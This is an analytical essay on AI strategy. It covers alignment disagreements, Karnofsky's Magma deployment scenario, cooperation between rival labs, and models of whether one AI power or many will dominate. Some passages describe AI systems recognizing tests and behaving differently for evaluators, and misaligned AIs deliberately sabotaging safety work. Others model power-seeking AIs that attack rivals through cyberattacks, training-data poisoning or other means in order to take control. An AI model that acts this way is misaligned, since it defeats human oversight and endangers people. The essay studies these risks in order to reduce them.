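Much of the disagreement about alignment is over whether methods that work on weaker systems will keep working on ones that could take over. Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved* reports that parts of alignment are proving easier with current models than researchers feared. But Jan Leike, who formerly led OpenAI's work on aligning superintelligence, says researchers have been working "on easy mode" because the models are not yet really superhuman. Ryan Greenblatt, another alignment researcher, expects many methods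 to break down once models are superhuman.

Better behavior in tests is weaker evidence than it looks, because AI systems can often recognize a test. Gibbs reports Christiano as saying that they already adjust their behavior to suit the evaluator. This supports MIRI's comparison with Bob, though it doesn't show that the systems would seize power if they could. Researchers could learn more by using their work on each generation of systems to predict how the next will behave. A long series of correct predictions would favor Christiano's view of experiments, but MIRI would reply that nobody can safely check the most important prediction.

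They also disagree about how much useful work AI will do on alignment before people lose control of it. Suppose researchers need ten more years to solve alignment at their present speed, and AI assistance makes them ten times faster. They would finish in a year, but if AI became uncontrollable after six months, they would have done only half the work. MIRI considers it unsound to use unaligned AIs to align a superintelligence, so it would doubt that even half would get done. AI assistants could produce proposals much faster than anyone could tell which ones were safe.

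The remaining dispute is about how much governments and companies must do to stop dangerous projects, and whether they will do it in time. How much time they have is also uncertain. In Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo gives a more than 50 percent chance that a rapid intelligence explosion will produce AI better than any human expert before 2029, and Ege Erdil gives about 20 percent. Kokotajlo expects superintelligence in 2027, while Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040. A treaty that took governments five years to negotiate and put into force would come about four years too late on Kokotajlo's forecast and nearly a decade early on Erdil's.

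## What could the holder of an aligned system do without force?

A leading company could do a good deal about its rivals without attacking them or waiting for a treaty. In 2022 Holden Karnofsky described some of the options and compared the deployment problem to "racing through a minefield". Each racer wants to be ahead, but anyone who moves too fast may set off a mine that endangers them all.

In the longer analysis behind this analogy, Karnofsky imagines a major AI company called Magma. Magma has good reason to think that within a year it can build transformative AI, which could automate nearly everything people do to advance science and technology. It has between six months and two years before anyone else is likely to deploy something comparable. The world is otherwise much as it is today.

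Magma has to balance two risks. If it hurries, its own system may take over ("action risk"). If it waits, a less careful developer may deploy one that takes over ("inaction risk"). If all the cautious developers held back, the incautious ones would end up with the most powerful AI. Karnofsky hopes that the cautious companies and governments will always have enough combined power to "contain" the others, by keeping them from deploying misaligned AI or by keeping that AI from causing a catastrophe.

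Karnofsky also imagines an International AI Agency, or IAIA, which tracks AI projects and tries to get dangerous ones changed or shut down. It could be anything from a private nonprofit to a treaty-backed body. His scenario is close to a best case, because he assumes that Magma and the IAIA both act well and trust each other. He admits that real relations could be worse.

### Making alignment cheap and giving it away

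Magma first has to align its own system. Once it trusts that system, it can use it to find simpler alignment methods that take fewer resources, and offer them to everyone else. This would help most with rivals who would be careful if it were easier. Karnofsky thinks a worrying number of developers might not bother even with a method that took only 10 percent more effort.

Magma would have to do more than its customers demand, because a system can be safe enough to sell long before it is safe enough to trust with real power. It would also have to give rivals something valuable. The IAIA could then set a standard, for example that any system above a certain level of ability must do as well in alignment tests as one trained with Magma's best methods.

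Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, relies on a similar process, which he calls a "race to the top". In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he writes that other companies can adopt safety methods once someone publishes them. He also describes pressure through hiring. When recruits join Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down, and he says those companies almost always become more interested in that practice.

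Shaya Zarkesh, a former Anthropic researcher, is less confident and argued in a letter to former colleagues that setting an example may have little effect on labs that don't trust or talk to Anthropic, according to EconoTimes' *Former Anthropic Researcher Says AI Safety May Require Trust Among Rival Labs* (2026). Amodei's hiring story is also about companies competing for the same people, so setting an example probably wouldn't work as well on a lab in another country that recruits from a different pool.

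Giving alignment methods away could backfire if they also make AI more capable. Training on human feedback, for instance, came partly out of alignment research and also made chatbots much better products. A shared method could also make rivals confident enough to build systems too powerful for it to align. Amodei acknowledges the related problem that leading gives a company more influence over others but also speeds up the field.

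### Showing others the danger

Magma can also measure how dangerous its systems are and share the results. Rivals who doubt the danger may slow down if they see good evidence, and governments may act on it. In *How might we align transformative AI if it's developed very soon?*, Karnofsky wrote that if Magma found a major threat of misalignment, it should use the evidence to argue for slowing AI development everywhere. If the danger turned out to be low, cautious developers could go ahead with less worry.

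Observing systems in ordinary use may not produce this evidence. Karnofsky suggests examining systems' inner workings, building AIs to audit other AIs, and training fairly weak systems to show dangerous patterns.

Rivals can also learn from a warning how advanced the company issuing it is. Ding (2026), in *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals*, models a lab that can warn defenders about a dangerous capability only after finding verifiable evidence of it. The warning leads defenders to reduce the hazard, but a competitor may take it as a sign of progress and bring forward its next research investment. In the model, the most advanced labs lose more when competitors speed up, so they withhold warnings more often.

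Still, if the lab's only reason to warn is to make a shared accident less likely, voluntary warnings reduce the overall risk in Ding's model. Such a lab warns only when it expects the warning to prevent more risk than the rival's reaction would add. Suppose, for illustration, that a warning would cut the chance of an accident from 4 percent to 2 percent, but that the rival would add 3 percentage points if it sped up. The lab would then warn if the chance of the rival speeding up was less than two thirds. Ding finds that outside rewards for warning can remove the guarantee that warnings reduce risk, because a lab might then issue warnings that do more harm than good.

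### Deals between competitors

Two companies may both want to be careful and still race, because each fears the other will win. Karnofsky suggests they make a deal, which could range from sharing safety research to merging. Companies could also own shares in one another, so that each would gain something if the other won.

The race calculation in the section on adoption gives a rough idea of how cross-ownership might affect the use of safety methods. In it, a developer that put the risk of disaster at 10 percent, and whose enmity toward its rival was 0.5, would skip a safety method that took more than two and a half months. If cross-ownership reduced its enmity to 0.3, the developer would use one that took up to five months.

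Deals like this would give rivals something to gain from staying behind. Without such deals, a leader that pulls further ahead may make the others more reckless. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, falling behind pushed players toward unsafe choices.

Antitrust law is an obstacle, since an agreement to slow down can look like an agreement not to compete. Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026) quotes Chris Lehane, OpenAI's policy chief, as saying in September that the three companies had been in contact on safety for several weeks and did not need a waiver. Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff had proposed a narrow exemption for sharing information about loss of control, cyber and biological threats, and Chinese attempts to extract data. *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*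 (Gold, 2026) reports on an effort to pass an exemption as part of the annual defense bill.

People disagree about whether such a law is necessary. *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* (Schnabel and Crane, 2026) supports a bill to keep antitrust law from deterring legitimate work on security risks. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the big AI companies' request for an exemption a ruse. The Banks-Schiff exemption covers sharing information, so an agreement between companies to delay their next systems might still be illegal.

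A deal can also fail if it leaves out a competitor. If the two leading companies stop for six months and a third is four months behind, the third will be ahead before they start again. A merger that ended a race would create a more powerful company.

### Deciding what to share, and with whom

Karnofsky thinks Magma should share safety techniques and evidence of danger widely. It should be more careful about demonstrations of what its best systems can do, because these might prompt others to race or give them ideas about what to build. It should keep its model weights secret, because anyone who stole them would have the system without having to be as cautious as Magma.

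Protecting model weights from a determined government could require far better security than a business would normally pay for. Karnofsky also wants companies to practice making these decisions before much depends on them, and to work out legal arrangements for telling trusted competitors things they would not publish. He expects the first attempts to be clumsy.

The hardest cases are methods that make AI both safer and more powerful. Karnofsky would sometimes share these only with cautious labs, but he doesn't say how Magma would decide which labs are cautious. Under this policy, the developers who most need a better alignment method may also be the last to get it. In the case of the leading company and its five rivals, withholding a method from the most reckless rival makes sense only if speeding up that rival would add more risk of disaster than the method's safety benefits would remove.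 If the rival is about to build an equally powerful system anyway, withholding the method achieves very little.

### Watching other projects

Gifts and deals can't stop a project nobody knows about. Karnofsky imagines a form of monitoring that starts when researchers develop tests for dangerous AI and the leading companies voluntarily commit not to build or deploy a system that fails them. Investors and potential employees press new companies to do the same, and eventually governments put the tests into laws and treaties. Governments could also look for large computing projects whose owners have said nothing about safety, much as the United States already looks for signs of secret nuclear programs.

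Something like the private version of the IAIA may soon exist. According to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*, the three companies plan to create a safety standards body without government oversight and hope to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. A body like this could agree on tests quickly, but it couldn't make an outsider take them. Its founders would also judge their own products, so a lenient standard might reassure people when it shouldn't.

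Monitoring would also make deals easier to keep. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) summarizes a model by Fudenberg and Koh in which two firms find it harder to keep to a slower pace when they can't see each other's capabilities. But inspectors could leak what they see, and a company that learns it is only slightly behind may speed up. Karnofsky suggests that companies inspect one another using AI systems that report only signs of danger. He also worries that a government that learns how close a rival is might rush to deploy its most powerful AI.

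### Using safe systems for defense

Karnofsky wants Magma to deploy its system quickly once it is confident that the system is safe. The system could find and fix security holes before a misaligned AI exploited them, look for signs of AI systems acting on their own, and compete with unsafe systems for money and customers. Magma could also give countries a reason to accept monitoring by refusing to sell to those that did not.

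Magma would need to keep improving its systems to stay ahead, and its methods would have to keep working on the improved systems. It would also need many customers. Karnofsky says the plan might fail even if the safe systems had several times the resources of the dangerous ones, because attacking may be much easier than defending.

This measure would backfire worst if Magma were wrong that its system is aligned, because Magma would then have put a misaligned AI into the world's security software and much of the world's economy. Karnofsky warns that a company will find it easy to believe its own systems are safer than everyone else's. Wide deployment also gives competitors more opportunities to copy a system's skills through distillation.

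*Discussing how to align transformative AI if it's developed* extends the Magma scenario and gives two people's estimates, 25 percent and 56 percent, of the chance that Magma avoids an existential catastrophe caused by AI. They expected that doubling the effort to reduce the risk would lower it by only about 3 percent and 0.4 percent, respectively, in relative terms. For the more pessimistic of the two, the risk would fall from 75 percent to about 73 percent.

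### Keeping safety ahead of capability

Karnofsky expects safe AI systems to help with every one of these measures. Carlsmith, in *AI for AI safety*, makes this help the center of the strategy. He wants developers to put as much AI labor as they can into making AI safe, and sees several uses for it:

- **Alignment research.** AI systems propose ideas, criticize them, run experiments and interpret the results.
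- **Risk evaluation.** They design tests, forecast what the next systems will be able to do and build examples of misbehavior for people to study.
- **Coordination.** They help negotiators find acceptable deals and help engineers design ways to check that everyone is keeping them.
- **Resilience.** They strengthen cybersecurity, detect attempts to manipulate people and speed up the development of vaccines.

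Carlsmith describes two feedback loops. In the first, better AI speeds up the research that produces still better AI. In the second, AI that people can use safely helps them make more capable systems safe to use. A developer must never have a system more capable than it can handle safely, so the second loop must either keep up with the first or help people slow it down.

Suppose we could measure capability in points, and a developer could safely handle a system 10 points more capable than its current best. If capability rises by 5 points a month and the safe limit rises by 3, the margin disappears after five months. The developer can avoid this by slowing capability growth to 3 points a month or by speeding up safety work so that the limit rises by 5. If AI accelerates capability research while safety research still depends on people, the margin disappears much sooner. Carlsmith's next essay,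 *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, calls that situation "a recipe for disaster" unless people greatly restrain capabilities. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) likewise argues for slowing down to give risk prevention time to keep up.

One commenter on Carlsmith's essay asked whose limits these were, since humanity's survival depends on every developer staying within a safe range. Carlsmith replied that he had discussed multiple developers in an earlier essay and left them out of this one for simplicity. But in the case of the leading company and its five rivals, having multiple developers is the main problem. The leader could stay well within its own limit for years while a rival with the same capabilities and worse methods exceeded its limit in a month.

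Carlsmith suggests that a good time to slow down may be when AI can greatly improve safety but can't yet overpower humanity. He calls this the "sweet spot" and accepts that it may be very short or not exist. He isn't certain that restraint should be saved until then, because slowing down earlier might make it easier to slow down again later. He also gives three main objections to his strategy of using AI for safety work. People may be unable to tell good safety work from bad, misaligned AIs may deliberately do the work badly, and any AI capable enough to help may be capable enough to take over. A company whose system is aligned doesn't have to worry about sabotage or a takeover by that system, but it still has to judge the system's work because an honest AI can be wrong.

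Two practical worries are that AI may become good at capability research before it becomes good at safety research, and that companies may spend too little on safety. Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but speaks only for himself, considers restraint extremely important even if automated alignment research works. He is skeptical, though, of plans that depend on restraint alone. Unlike a pivotal act, his strategy could succeed through a very large number of small improvements by many people and systems.

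### How it looks to those who are behind

Karnofsky mostly asks what the leader should do. The "rival AI deployment problem" is the same situation from the point of view of a government that is behind. The government learns that a rival state has a more than 75 percent chance of being able to deploy advanced AI within two years. It fears that the rival will be careless or will use the AI to impose its own values. It can accept the deployment, negotiate an agreement beforehand, or threaten the rival.

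States sometimes accept a loss of power. The Soviet Union dissolved without a major war, and Britain let the United States replace it as the leading power. But by one count, 12 of 16 historical challenges to a leading power ended in war, so a leader would be unwise to count on acceptance. Threats could begin with sanctions or sabotage and escalate to military strikes. The Stuxnet cyberattack destroyed many of Iran's centrifuges but only delayed its nuclear program. Against a great power, the same approach could start a war.

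An agreement before deployment may be the least bad of these options. One clause would bar everyone from deploying advanced AI until it is provably aligned, and another would set out what the AI may be used for. Almost every state could accept the safety clause in principle, since hardly anyone wants a misaligned AI, but nobody has established what would count as proof of alignment. The clause on uses would be harder to agree on. States might readily approve using AI for medical research or clean energy, but using it to prevent global catastrophes could involve surveillance and interference in other countries.

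Alignment does not settle this second question. A rival's obedient system could be more frightening than a faulty one, because it would do exactly what the rival wanted. So if Magma offers to share only its safety methods, it may reassure people who fear an accident but not those who fear Magma or its government. To reassure people who fear Magma or its government, it would have to accept limits on how it used its own system and let others check that it kept to them.

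It is not obvious why a state about to win would accept such limits. A commenter on the argument thought the best reason would be a credible threat that other countries would band together and invade. If so, the agreement would still depend on the threat of force. A leader might also agree because it feared an accident or wasn't sure of its lead, and both reasons would be stronger early in the race. The case for an agreement also assumes that states run the main projects and that one system arrives suddenly. Companies that advanced gradually might have more chances to negotiate, but there would be more of them to persuade.

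### What fits into 12 months

Suppose Magma has a 12-month lead over five rivals. It spends the first four months testing its system before trusting it. The rivals start training comparable systems in month eight and finish in month 12. These dates are invented to illustrate which measures would come in time.

| Measure | When it could begin to help | Does it need a government? |
|---|---|---|
| Protecting Magma's weights | Before month 0, or it may be too late | Probably, against foreign spies |
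| Evidence of danger | Months 1 to 4 | No, but governments are an important audience |
| Deals with willing rivals | Months 3 to 9 | Perhaps, to settle antitrust questions |
| Alignment methods for rivals | Months 4 to 8 | Only for rivals who refuse them |
| Fixing security holes | From month 4 | Partly, for public systems and infrastructure |
| Inspecting unwilling projects | After month 12, unless a law already exists | Yes |
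| An agreement between states | After month 12, unless talks are well advanced | Yes |

Magma has only four months to turn its method into something the rivals can use and to persuade them to use it. If testing took eight months instead of four, Magma would have no time left before the rivals started training. They could still apply parts of the method to a finished system, but any part that depended on how the system was trained would have to wait for the next one. Magma could save time by sharing results before it was sure of them, but it would risk spreading a method that didn't work.

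Fixing security holes could begin as soon as Magma trusted its system, but organizations would need time to install the corrections. If AI found every serious flaw in a hospital's software in a day and the hospital took six months to install the fixes, the hospital would be protected two months before the rivals finished. An organization that took nine months would still be vulnerable when they finished.

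Magma's defensive systems could stay ahead for more than 12 months. In month 12 the rivals will have what Magma had at the start, but by then Magma may have something much better. To keep that lead, Magma would need its alignment methods to keep working on the newer systems, and theft could still end the lead in a day.

A lead of 12 months would also be unusually long by current standards. StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) quotes Amodei as writing that US frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. Lifland's *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026) argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, far longer than the US lead over China, and so would probably require international coordination. If Magma's lead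 were only four months, its rivals would catch up just as it finished testing its system.

Laws are slow by comparison. In September 2026, while the leaders of several AI companies were publicly calling for restraint, Claims Journal reported that no AI proposal in the US Congress had more than a slim chance of passing that year. A government might move faster after a frightening demonstration, but it would still need inspectors and some idea of what to look for. For inspections to help within the 12 months, somebody would have to set most of this up before Magma's lead began.

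If all of Magma's own efforts go well, four of its five rivals might be using its method by month 12. The fifth might think the danger is exaggerated, or refuse to let a competitor tell it how to train its systems. Magma could offer it money, shares or free help, and the company could still say no. Only a government could then lawfully stop it, and if the company were in another country, that country's government would have to agree.

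## Will advanced AI leave one dominant power or many?

If Magma had a decisive strategic advantage, it could overrule the rival that refused its help. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Nick Bostrom defines a decisive strategic advantage as a lead in technology and other resources large enough for complete world domination. Its holder could turn the world into a singleton but would not have to. The United States was the only country with atomic bombs from July 1945 until the Soviet Union tested one in August 1949. Some people, including the philosopher Bertrand Russell, suggested threatening the Soviet Union with war unless it accepted international control of nuclear weapons. The United States did not make this threat, which might have failed because the country had so few bombs at first.

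Bostrom thought the outcome would depend largely on how long AI took to get from roughly human ability to far beyond it. If this takes hours or days, the first project will probably finish before any other starts. If it takes decades, several projects will probably advance together. If it takes months or a few years, either could happen.

### The Hanson-Yudkowsky debate

Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson argued about this in 2008 on Overcoming Bias, a blog they both wrote for, and again in person in 2011. Both thought machine intelligence could change the world very quickly, but they disagreed about whether one project could outrun everyone else combined.

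Yudkowsky thought advanced AI could leave one dominant power. He argued that an AI that redesigns itself gets better at doing so, and each improvement speeds up the next. He pointed out that a fairly small change in brain design, over a few million years, separates people from chimpanzees. If a few ideas about the design of minds matter that much, a small team might find them first, and its AI might overtake the rest of the world before anyone could copy it.

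Hanson thought that ability comes mostly from a huge stock of specific knowledge and skills, which people build up in many places. Any one project would produce a tiny part of this and get the rest from others. Farming and industry each made the economy grow many times faster, yet no tribe or country took over the world, because others traded with the pioneers and copied them. Hanson expected AI to bring another such jump, perhaps to an economy that doubled every few weeks or months, but with the gains spread across the world.

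Large language models have given some support to both Yudkowsky and Hanson. One general design can handle nearly every subject, which fits Yudkowsky's emphasis on a few powerful ideas. But training these models took an enormous amount of human writing and very expensive hardware, and several companies have built models of similar quality, as Hanson would have expected. Neither man could test in 2008 what happens when AI does much of the work of improving AI.

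### How much a head start is worth

Suppose a leader and a follower both double in capability every d months, and the follower is L months behind. At month t the leader's capability is 2^(t/d) and the follower's is 2^((t − L)/d). Dividing the first by the second gives

ratio = 2^(L/d).

The time t has dropped out, so under steady exponential growth the ratio never changes. The leader's margin grows in absolute terms, but so does everything the follower can do. What matters is how many doublings fit into the lead:

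| Doubling time | 2-month lead | 6-month lead | 12-month lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 1.1 | 1.4 | 2 |
| 6 months | 1.3 | 2 | 4 |
| 3 months | 1.6 | 4 | 16 |
| 1 month | 4 | 64 | 4,096 |

The ratio widens only if growth itself speeds up. Suppose the first doubling takes 12 months and each later one takes half as long as the one before. A follower on the same path, six months behind, then falls further and further back:

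| Month | Leader | Follower | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 2 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| 18 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| 21 | 8 | 2.8 | 2.8 |
| 22.5 | 16 | 3.4 | 4.8 |
| 23.25 | 32 | 3.7 | 8.7 |

Mathematically, the leader's capability becomes infinite at month 24, so something must slow its growth before then. But the follower may already have lost by the time that happens. Bostrom gives a similar example. Each project takes nine months to get from human-level AI to AI that drives most of its own improvement, and three more to reach strong superintelligence. A project with a six-month lead therefore reaches strong superintelligence three months before its rival's AI starts to drive most of its own improvement.

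Slowing growth has the opposite effect. Suppose two projects each start at 1 and add 1 every month, and one starts six months before the other. Seven months after the first project starts, its level is four times the second's, but after 31 months it is only 1.2 times as high.

### Will self-improvement speed up or slow down?

Research usually gets harder as people use up the easy ideas. Suppose AI does all the research, so that doubling its capability doubles the research done each month, and each doubling needs k times as much research as the last. Each doubling then takes k/2 times as long as the one before. If k is 1, ideas never get harder to find and the doubling time halves each time, as in the second table. If k is 1.5 and the first doubling takes 12 months, the next takes nine and the one after that less than seven. If k is 2, every doubling takes 12 months. If k is 3, the next two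 take 18 and 27 months.

Nobody knows the value of k. Beren Millidge, the AI researcher who contrasts "monotheistic" and "polytheistic" futures, thinks the circumstantial evidence points to diminishing returns. Developers have had to multiply the resources they put into training to get each further improvement. Progress in algorithms has looked roughly constant while the field has grown rapidly, so keeping up the same pace seems to take more and more researchers. Computer chips may be a counterexample, because they improved exponentially for decades and Millidge doubts that the industry's workforce grew as fast.

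The length of each cycle also matters. Early theories of a sudden takeoff assumed that an AI could think about as fast as a processor performs operations, billions of times a second. Millidge points out that today's models produce at most a few thousand tokens a second, and that training a successor seems to take three to six months. A leader six months ahead could therefore train one or two new generations before the follower reaches the leader's starting point. An AI might improve faster by learning as it works, or by rewriting the software around it without retraining the model. Millidge leans only weakly against a sudden takeoff.

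Chips and electricity limit how quickly a leader can pull ahead. An AI can come up with an idea in seconds, but people need months or years to build a data center and connect it to the grid. A follower with more hardware can also make up for worse software. If software efficiency doubles every six months, a follower six months behind has software half as efficient as the leader's, so it needs twice as many chips to do the same amount of AI work. The need for hardware makes it harder for a small project to overtake everyone else, but it would help a company or country that already had most of the chips.

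### How long can a leader keep its secrets?

The lead is fixed in the formula, but copying can shorten it. Suppose capability doubles every month and the leader is six months ahead, so its best system is 64 times as capable as the follower's. If the follower can steal each new system one month after the leader finishes it, the ratio falls to 2. The follower would still need enough chips to run the stolen system, and might not learn how to build the next one.

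Developers treat information about their progress as valuable to rivals. When METR investigated how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, the company redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it aimed to remove information that could accelerate other developers (*Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, 2026). OpenAI chose to be more open about one important measure of its models. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) acknowledges that this gives competitors a clearer view of where OpenAI stands but considers shared safety measures more urgent.

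### Turning intelligence into control

A leader must also use its advantage before the follower catches up. Millidge thinks a cyberattack would be the quickest way. An AI that broke into a rival's computers could delete its models or plant subtle errors that spoil its training runs. A biological attack on a rival's staff might take weeks or months to prepare. Winning elections or buying most of the world's chips would probably take too long if the gap is a few months. Subtler methods include poisoning a rival's training data and publishing false breakthroughs to waste its researchers' time.

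The philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein, who wrote *The polarity problem*, turn this into a simple model. It has two power-seeking AIs. The first needs an attack time, AT, to prepare an attack that would permanently disable the second. The second starts later by a lag time, LT, and needs a defense time, DT, to protect itself. One power remains if

AT < LT + DT.

If a second AI starts 60 days after the first and its defense takes 20 days, it is safe on day 80. An attack that takes the first AI 90 days would come too late, leaving two powers, but one that takes 70 days would let the first AI win. The attacker has an advantage because the defender has to make up for its late start.

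Nobody can know these times in advance, so Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein also work with probabilities. If either the lag or the defense time is longer than the attack time, the attacker is sure to win. Somebody who expects a lag of months but attacks and defenses that take days might see a 92 percent chance that this condition holds, and should then put the chance of a single power at 92 percent or more. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein also calculate the chance of a single power from the average and spread of each time, assuming that each follows a bell curve. If the lag averages 60 days, the attack six and the defense three, a single power is almost certain. If the lag averages 15 days, the attack 30 and the defense three, the chance is about 0.3 percent.

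Those examples use narrow spreads of one to three days. If the lag instead averages 50 days, the attack 90 and the defense 30, with standard deviations of 20, 40 and 20 days, the chance of a single power is about 42 percent. A forecaster this unsure of the times can't rule out either outcome.

In this model the length of the takeoff doesn't matter, because both AIs take equally long and the time cancels out. Bostrom's example suggests that the length does matter. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein recognize the conflict and trace it to their assumption that only timing decides whether an attack succeeds. Bostrom's view seems more realistic, because an AI 64 times as capable as its target would probably need less time to attack than one 1.4 times as capable.

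An AI might also decide against attacking. If it values victory at 1, peace at 0.6 and a failed attack at 0.2, attacking is worthwhile only when the chance of success is above 50 percent. If retaliation lowered the value of a failed attack to −1, the chance would have to be above 80 percent. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein expect the first AI to attack unless failure carries a substantial penalty. They are describing AIs that seek power for themselves, whereas an obedient AI would attack only if its owners told it to.

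More rivals make a single dominant power less likely. The leader would have to divide its resources among attacks and still disable every rival in time. An AI that isn't sure it is first also has more reason to spend its time on defense. Rivals can also join forces. If capabilities could simply be added together, a leader six months ahead of five equal rivals would outweigh all five combined only if capability doubled at least every 2.6 months.

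Millidge compares this to strategy games in which players build empires. Larger empires grow faster, so a player who gets ahead of computer-controlled opponents usually extends the lead and wins. Human opponents anticipate this and ally against whoever is ahead. He expects AIs to do the same, which could keep several in balance for a long time unless one grew extremely fast.

Measures that make a takeover harder can also make it harder to prevent misaligned AI. Better computer security protects everyone from a misaligned AI, but it also protects a misaligned project from an aligned leader that wants to shut it down. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein similarly note that more projects make a single dominant AI less likely but make it harder to stop everyone from building dangerous AI.

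### How close are the leading developers?

The gap between the best public models is small and has shrunk since 2023. GPT-4 spent about a year at the top of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. According to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), the second-longest lead lasted just over three months. The Decoder reports that first place has changed hands 17 times since February 2024 and that models typically keep it for about seven weeks.

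Hong (2026) reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra were roughly tied at the top of the index in November 2026. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) ranks the same two models first and second on another index, with Google's Gemini 4 Carbon not far behind. A month earlier, Google had been closer to the frontier than at any time since February, according to Mantell and Stewart's *The Epoch Brief* (2026).

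Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scores 166 points on Epoch AI's index and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scores 164. Epoch AI found that the best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, so the gap is less than two months' progress. GPT-6 Astra set a record in mathematics but trailed Fable 5.1 by three points in software engineering, which may matter more for building the next AI.

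These near ties suggest that there will be many powers. If capability doubles once a year, a model seven weeks ahead is 1.1 times as capable as its rival. Even if capability doubled every month, it would be only about three times as capable. The gap between countries is larger. Epoch AI found that American developers have built every leading model since 2023 and that Chinese models have trailed by seven months on average, with a range of four to 14.

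However, one company could be several months ahead of another without the lead showing in public scores. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the forecaster Peter Wildeford, who points out that companies have unreleased models more powerful than the public ones and run their AIs with vastly more computing power than outsiders can.

### Is one company starting to pull away?

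METR's estimate that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as before is stronger evidence for a single power. If Anthropic kept this pace while equally advanced rivals stayed at the old one, it would make a year's progress in six months and lead them by six months' progress at the old pace. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) reports that METR attributes about 80 percent of the current acceleration to AI, with substantial uncertainty. Faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration.

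In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) argues that researchers must have sped up by much more than a factor of two. Progress comes partly from computing power and partly from better methods. If computing power grows no faster than before, doubling the overall pace of progress requires methods to improve three times as fast if they used to supply half of the progress, or 2.5 times as fast if they supplied two thirds. Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. In a simple model where labor and experiments matter equally, tripling the pace of discovery without more computing power takes nine times as much labor.

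To allow for uncertainty, Cotra uses a range of two to three for the speedup in methods, which gives four to nine for labor. She then raises the estimate to perhaps ten, because faster research also uses up the easy ideas faster. Thomas Kwa (*Notes*, 2026) had reached a lower figure for individual researchers in a METR research note from July. Anthropic had reported that its staff were adding eight times as much code per day, and Kwa argued from this that coding agents alone made them more than twice as productive.

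If better AI keeps speeding up the research that produces it, growth will accelerate as in the table where doubling times halve. Cotra says a naive extrapolation would imply superintelligence within a year. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over that period.

But the acceleration may be smaller than METR's main figure, or not unique to Anthropic. Lorica notes that the estimate falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes other companies' models. EconoTimes reports that the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the method, and that AI systems had not yet carried out major model-training tasks on their own.

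The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist (2024), in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, offers another explanation, that Anthropic was catching up. nostalgebraist observes that OpenAI's pace of progress roughly doubled in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, and that Anthropic's did the same in late 2025. Epoch AI also found that progress at the frontier accelerated by 90 percent in April 2024, roughly when reasoning models arrived, so a doubling of pace does not have to come from AI doing AI research. If the two companies made the same jump at different times, the evidence points toward many powers, since each will soon be able to do what the other can.

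OpenAI's own data show an even sharper change. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts unseen text after the first stage of training, so lower is better. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) calculates that OpenAI's loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. If this faster pace continued and other developers could not match it, one dominant power would become more likely.

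There are several reasons to doubt this interpretation. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that OpenAI's loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came almost three years later. *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026) suggests that OpenAI had failed to scale up this stage of training for two years and then applied two years of research at once. Such a catch-up would not happen again.

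Kaplan (2026) explains in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that loss also leaves out the second stage of training, reinforcement learning. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss, but Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, gives their capability scores as 127 and 149. At 14 points a year, that difference equals more than 18 months of progress. The broader capability indexes also show no sudden change to match the one in loss. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports METR's tentative explanation that models differ in how well they use longer outputs.

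The leading companies have stayed close together so far, and the claim that one will pull away is extrapolated from about a year of data. Advanced AI therefore seems more likely to leave many powers than one if progress continues at roughly its current speed. That forecast would change if one company's private models began to improve much faster than its rivals' and its methods stayed secret for several months.

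### One power without a sudden leap

A country could also come to dominate through ordinary economic growth. Suppose one country produces a quarter of the world's output. If it grows by 10 percent a year and everyone else by 3 percent, it will produce three quarters of it after about 33 years. If AI raises its growth to 30 percent, this would take a little over nine years. The country would not need to attack anybody or make a sudden breakthrough, but it would have to stop others from buying or copying its AI and growing just as fast.

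Large organizations usually become harder to manage as they grow, which has helped keep companies and empires from expanding forever. Millidge thinks AIs might escape much of this problem. Copies of one AI could share information far faster than people can talk, and their owner would hope they did not work against each other. An early leader could then keep growing much longer than a human organization.

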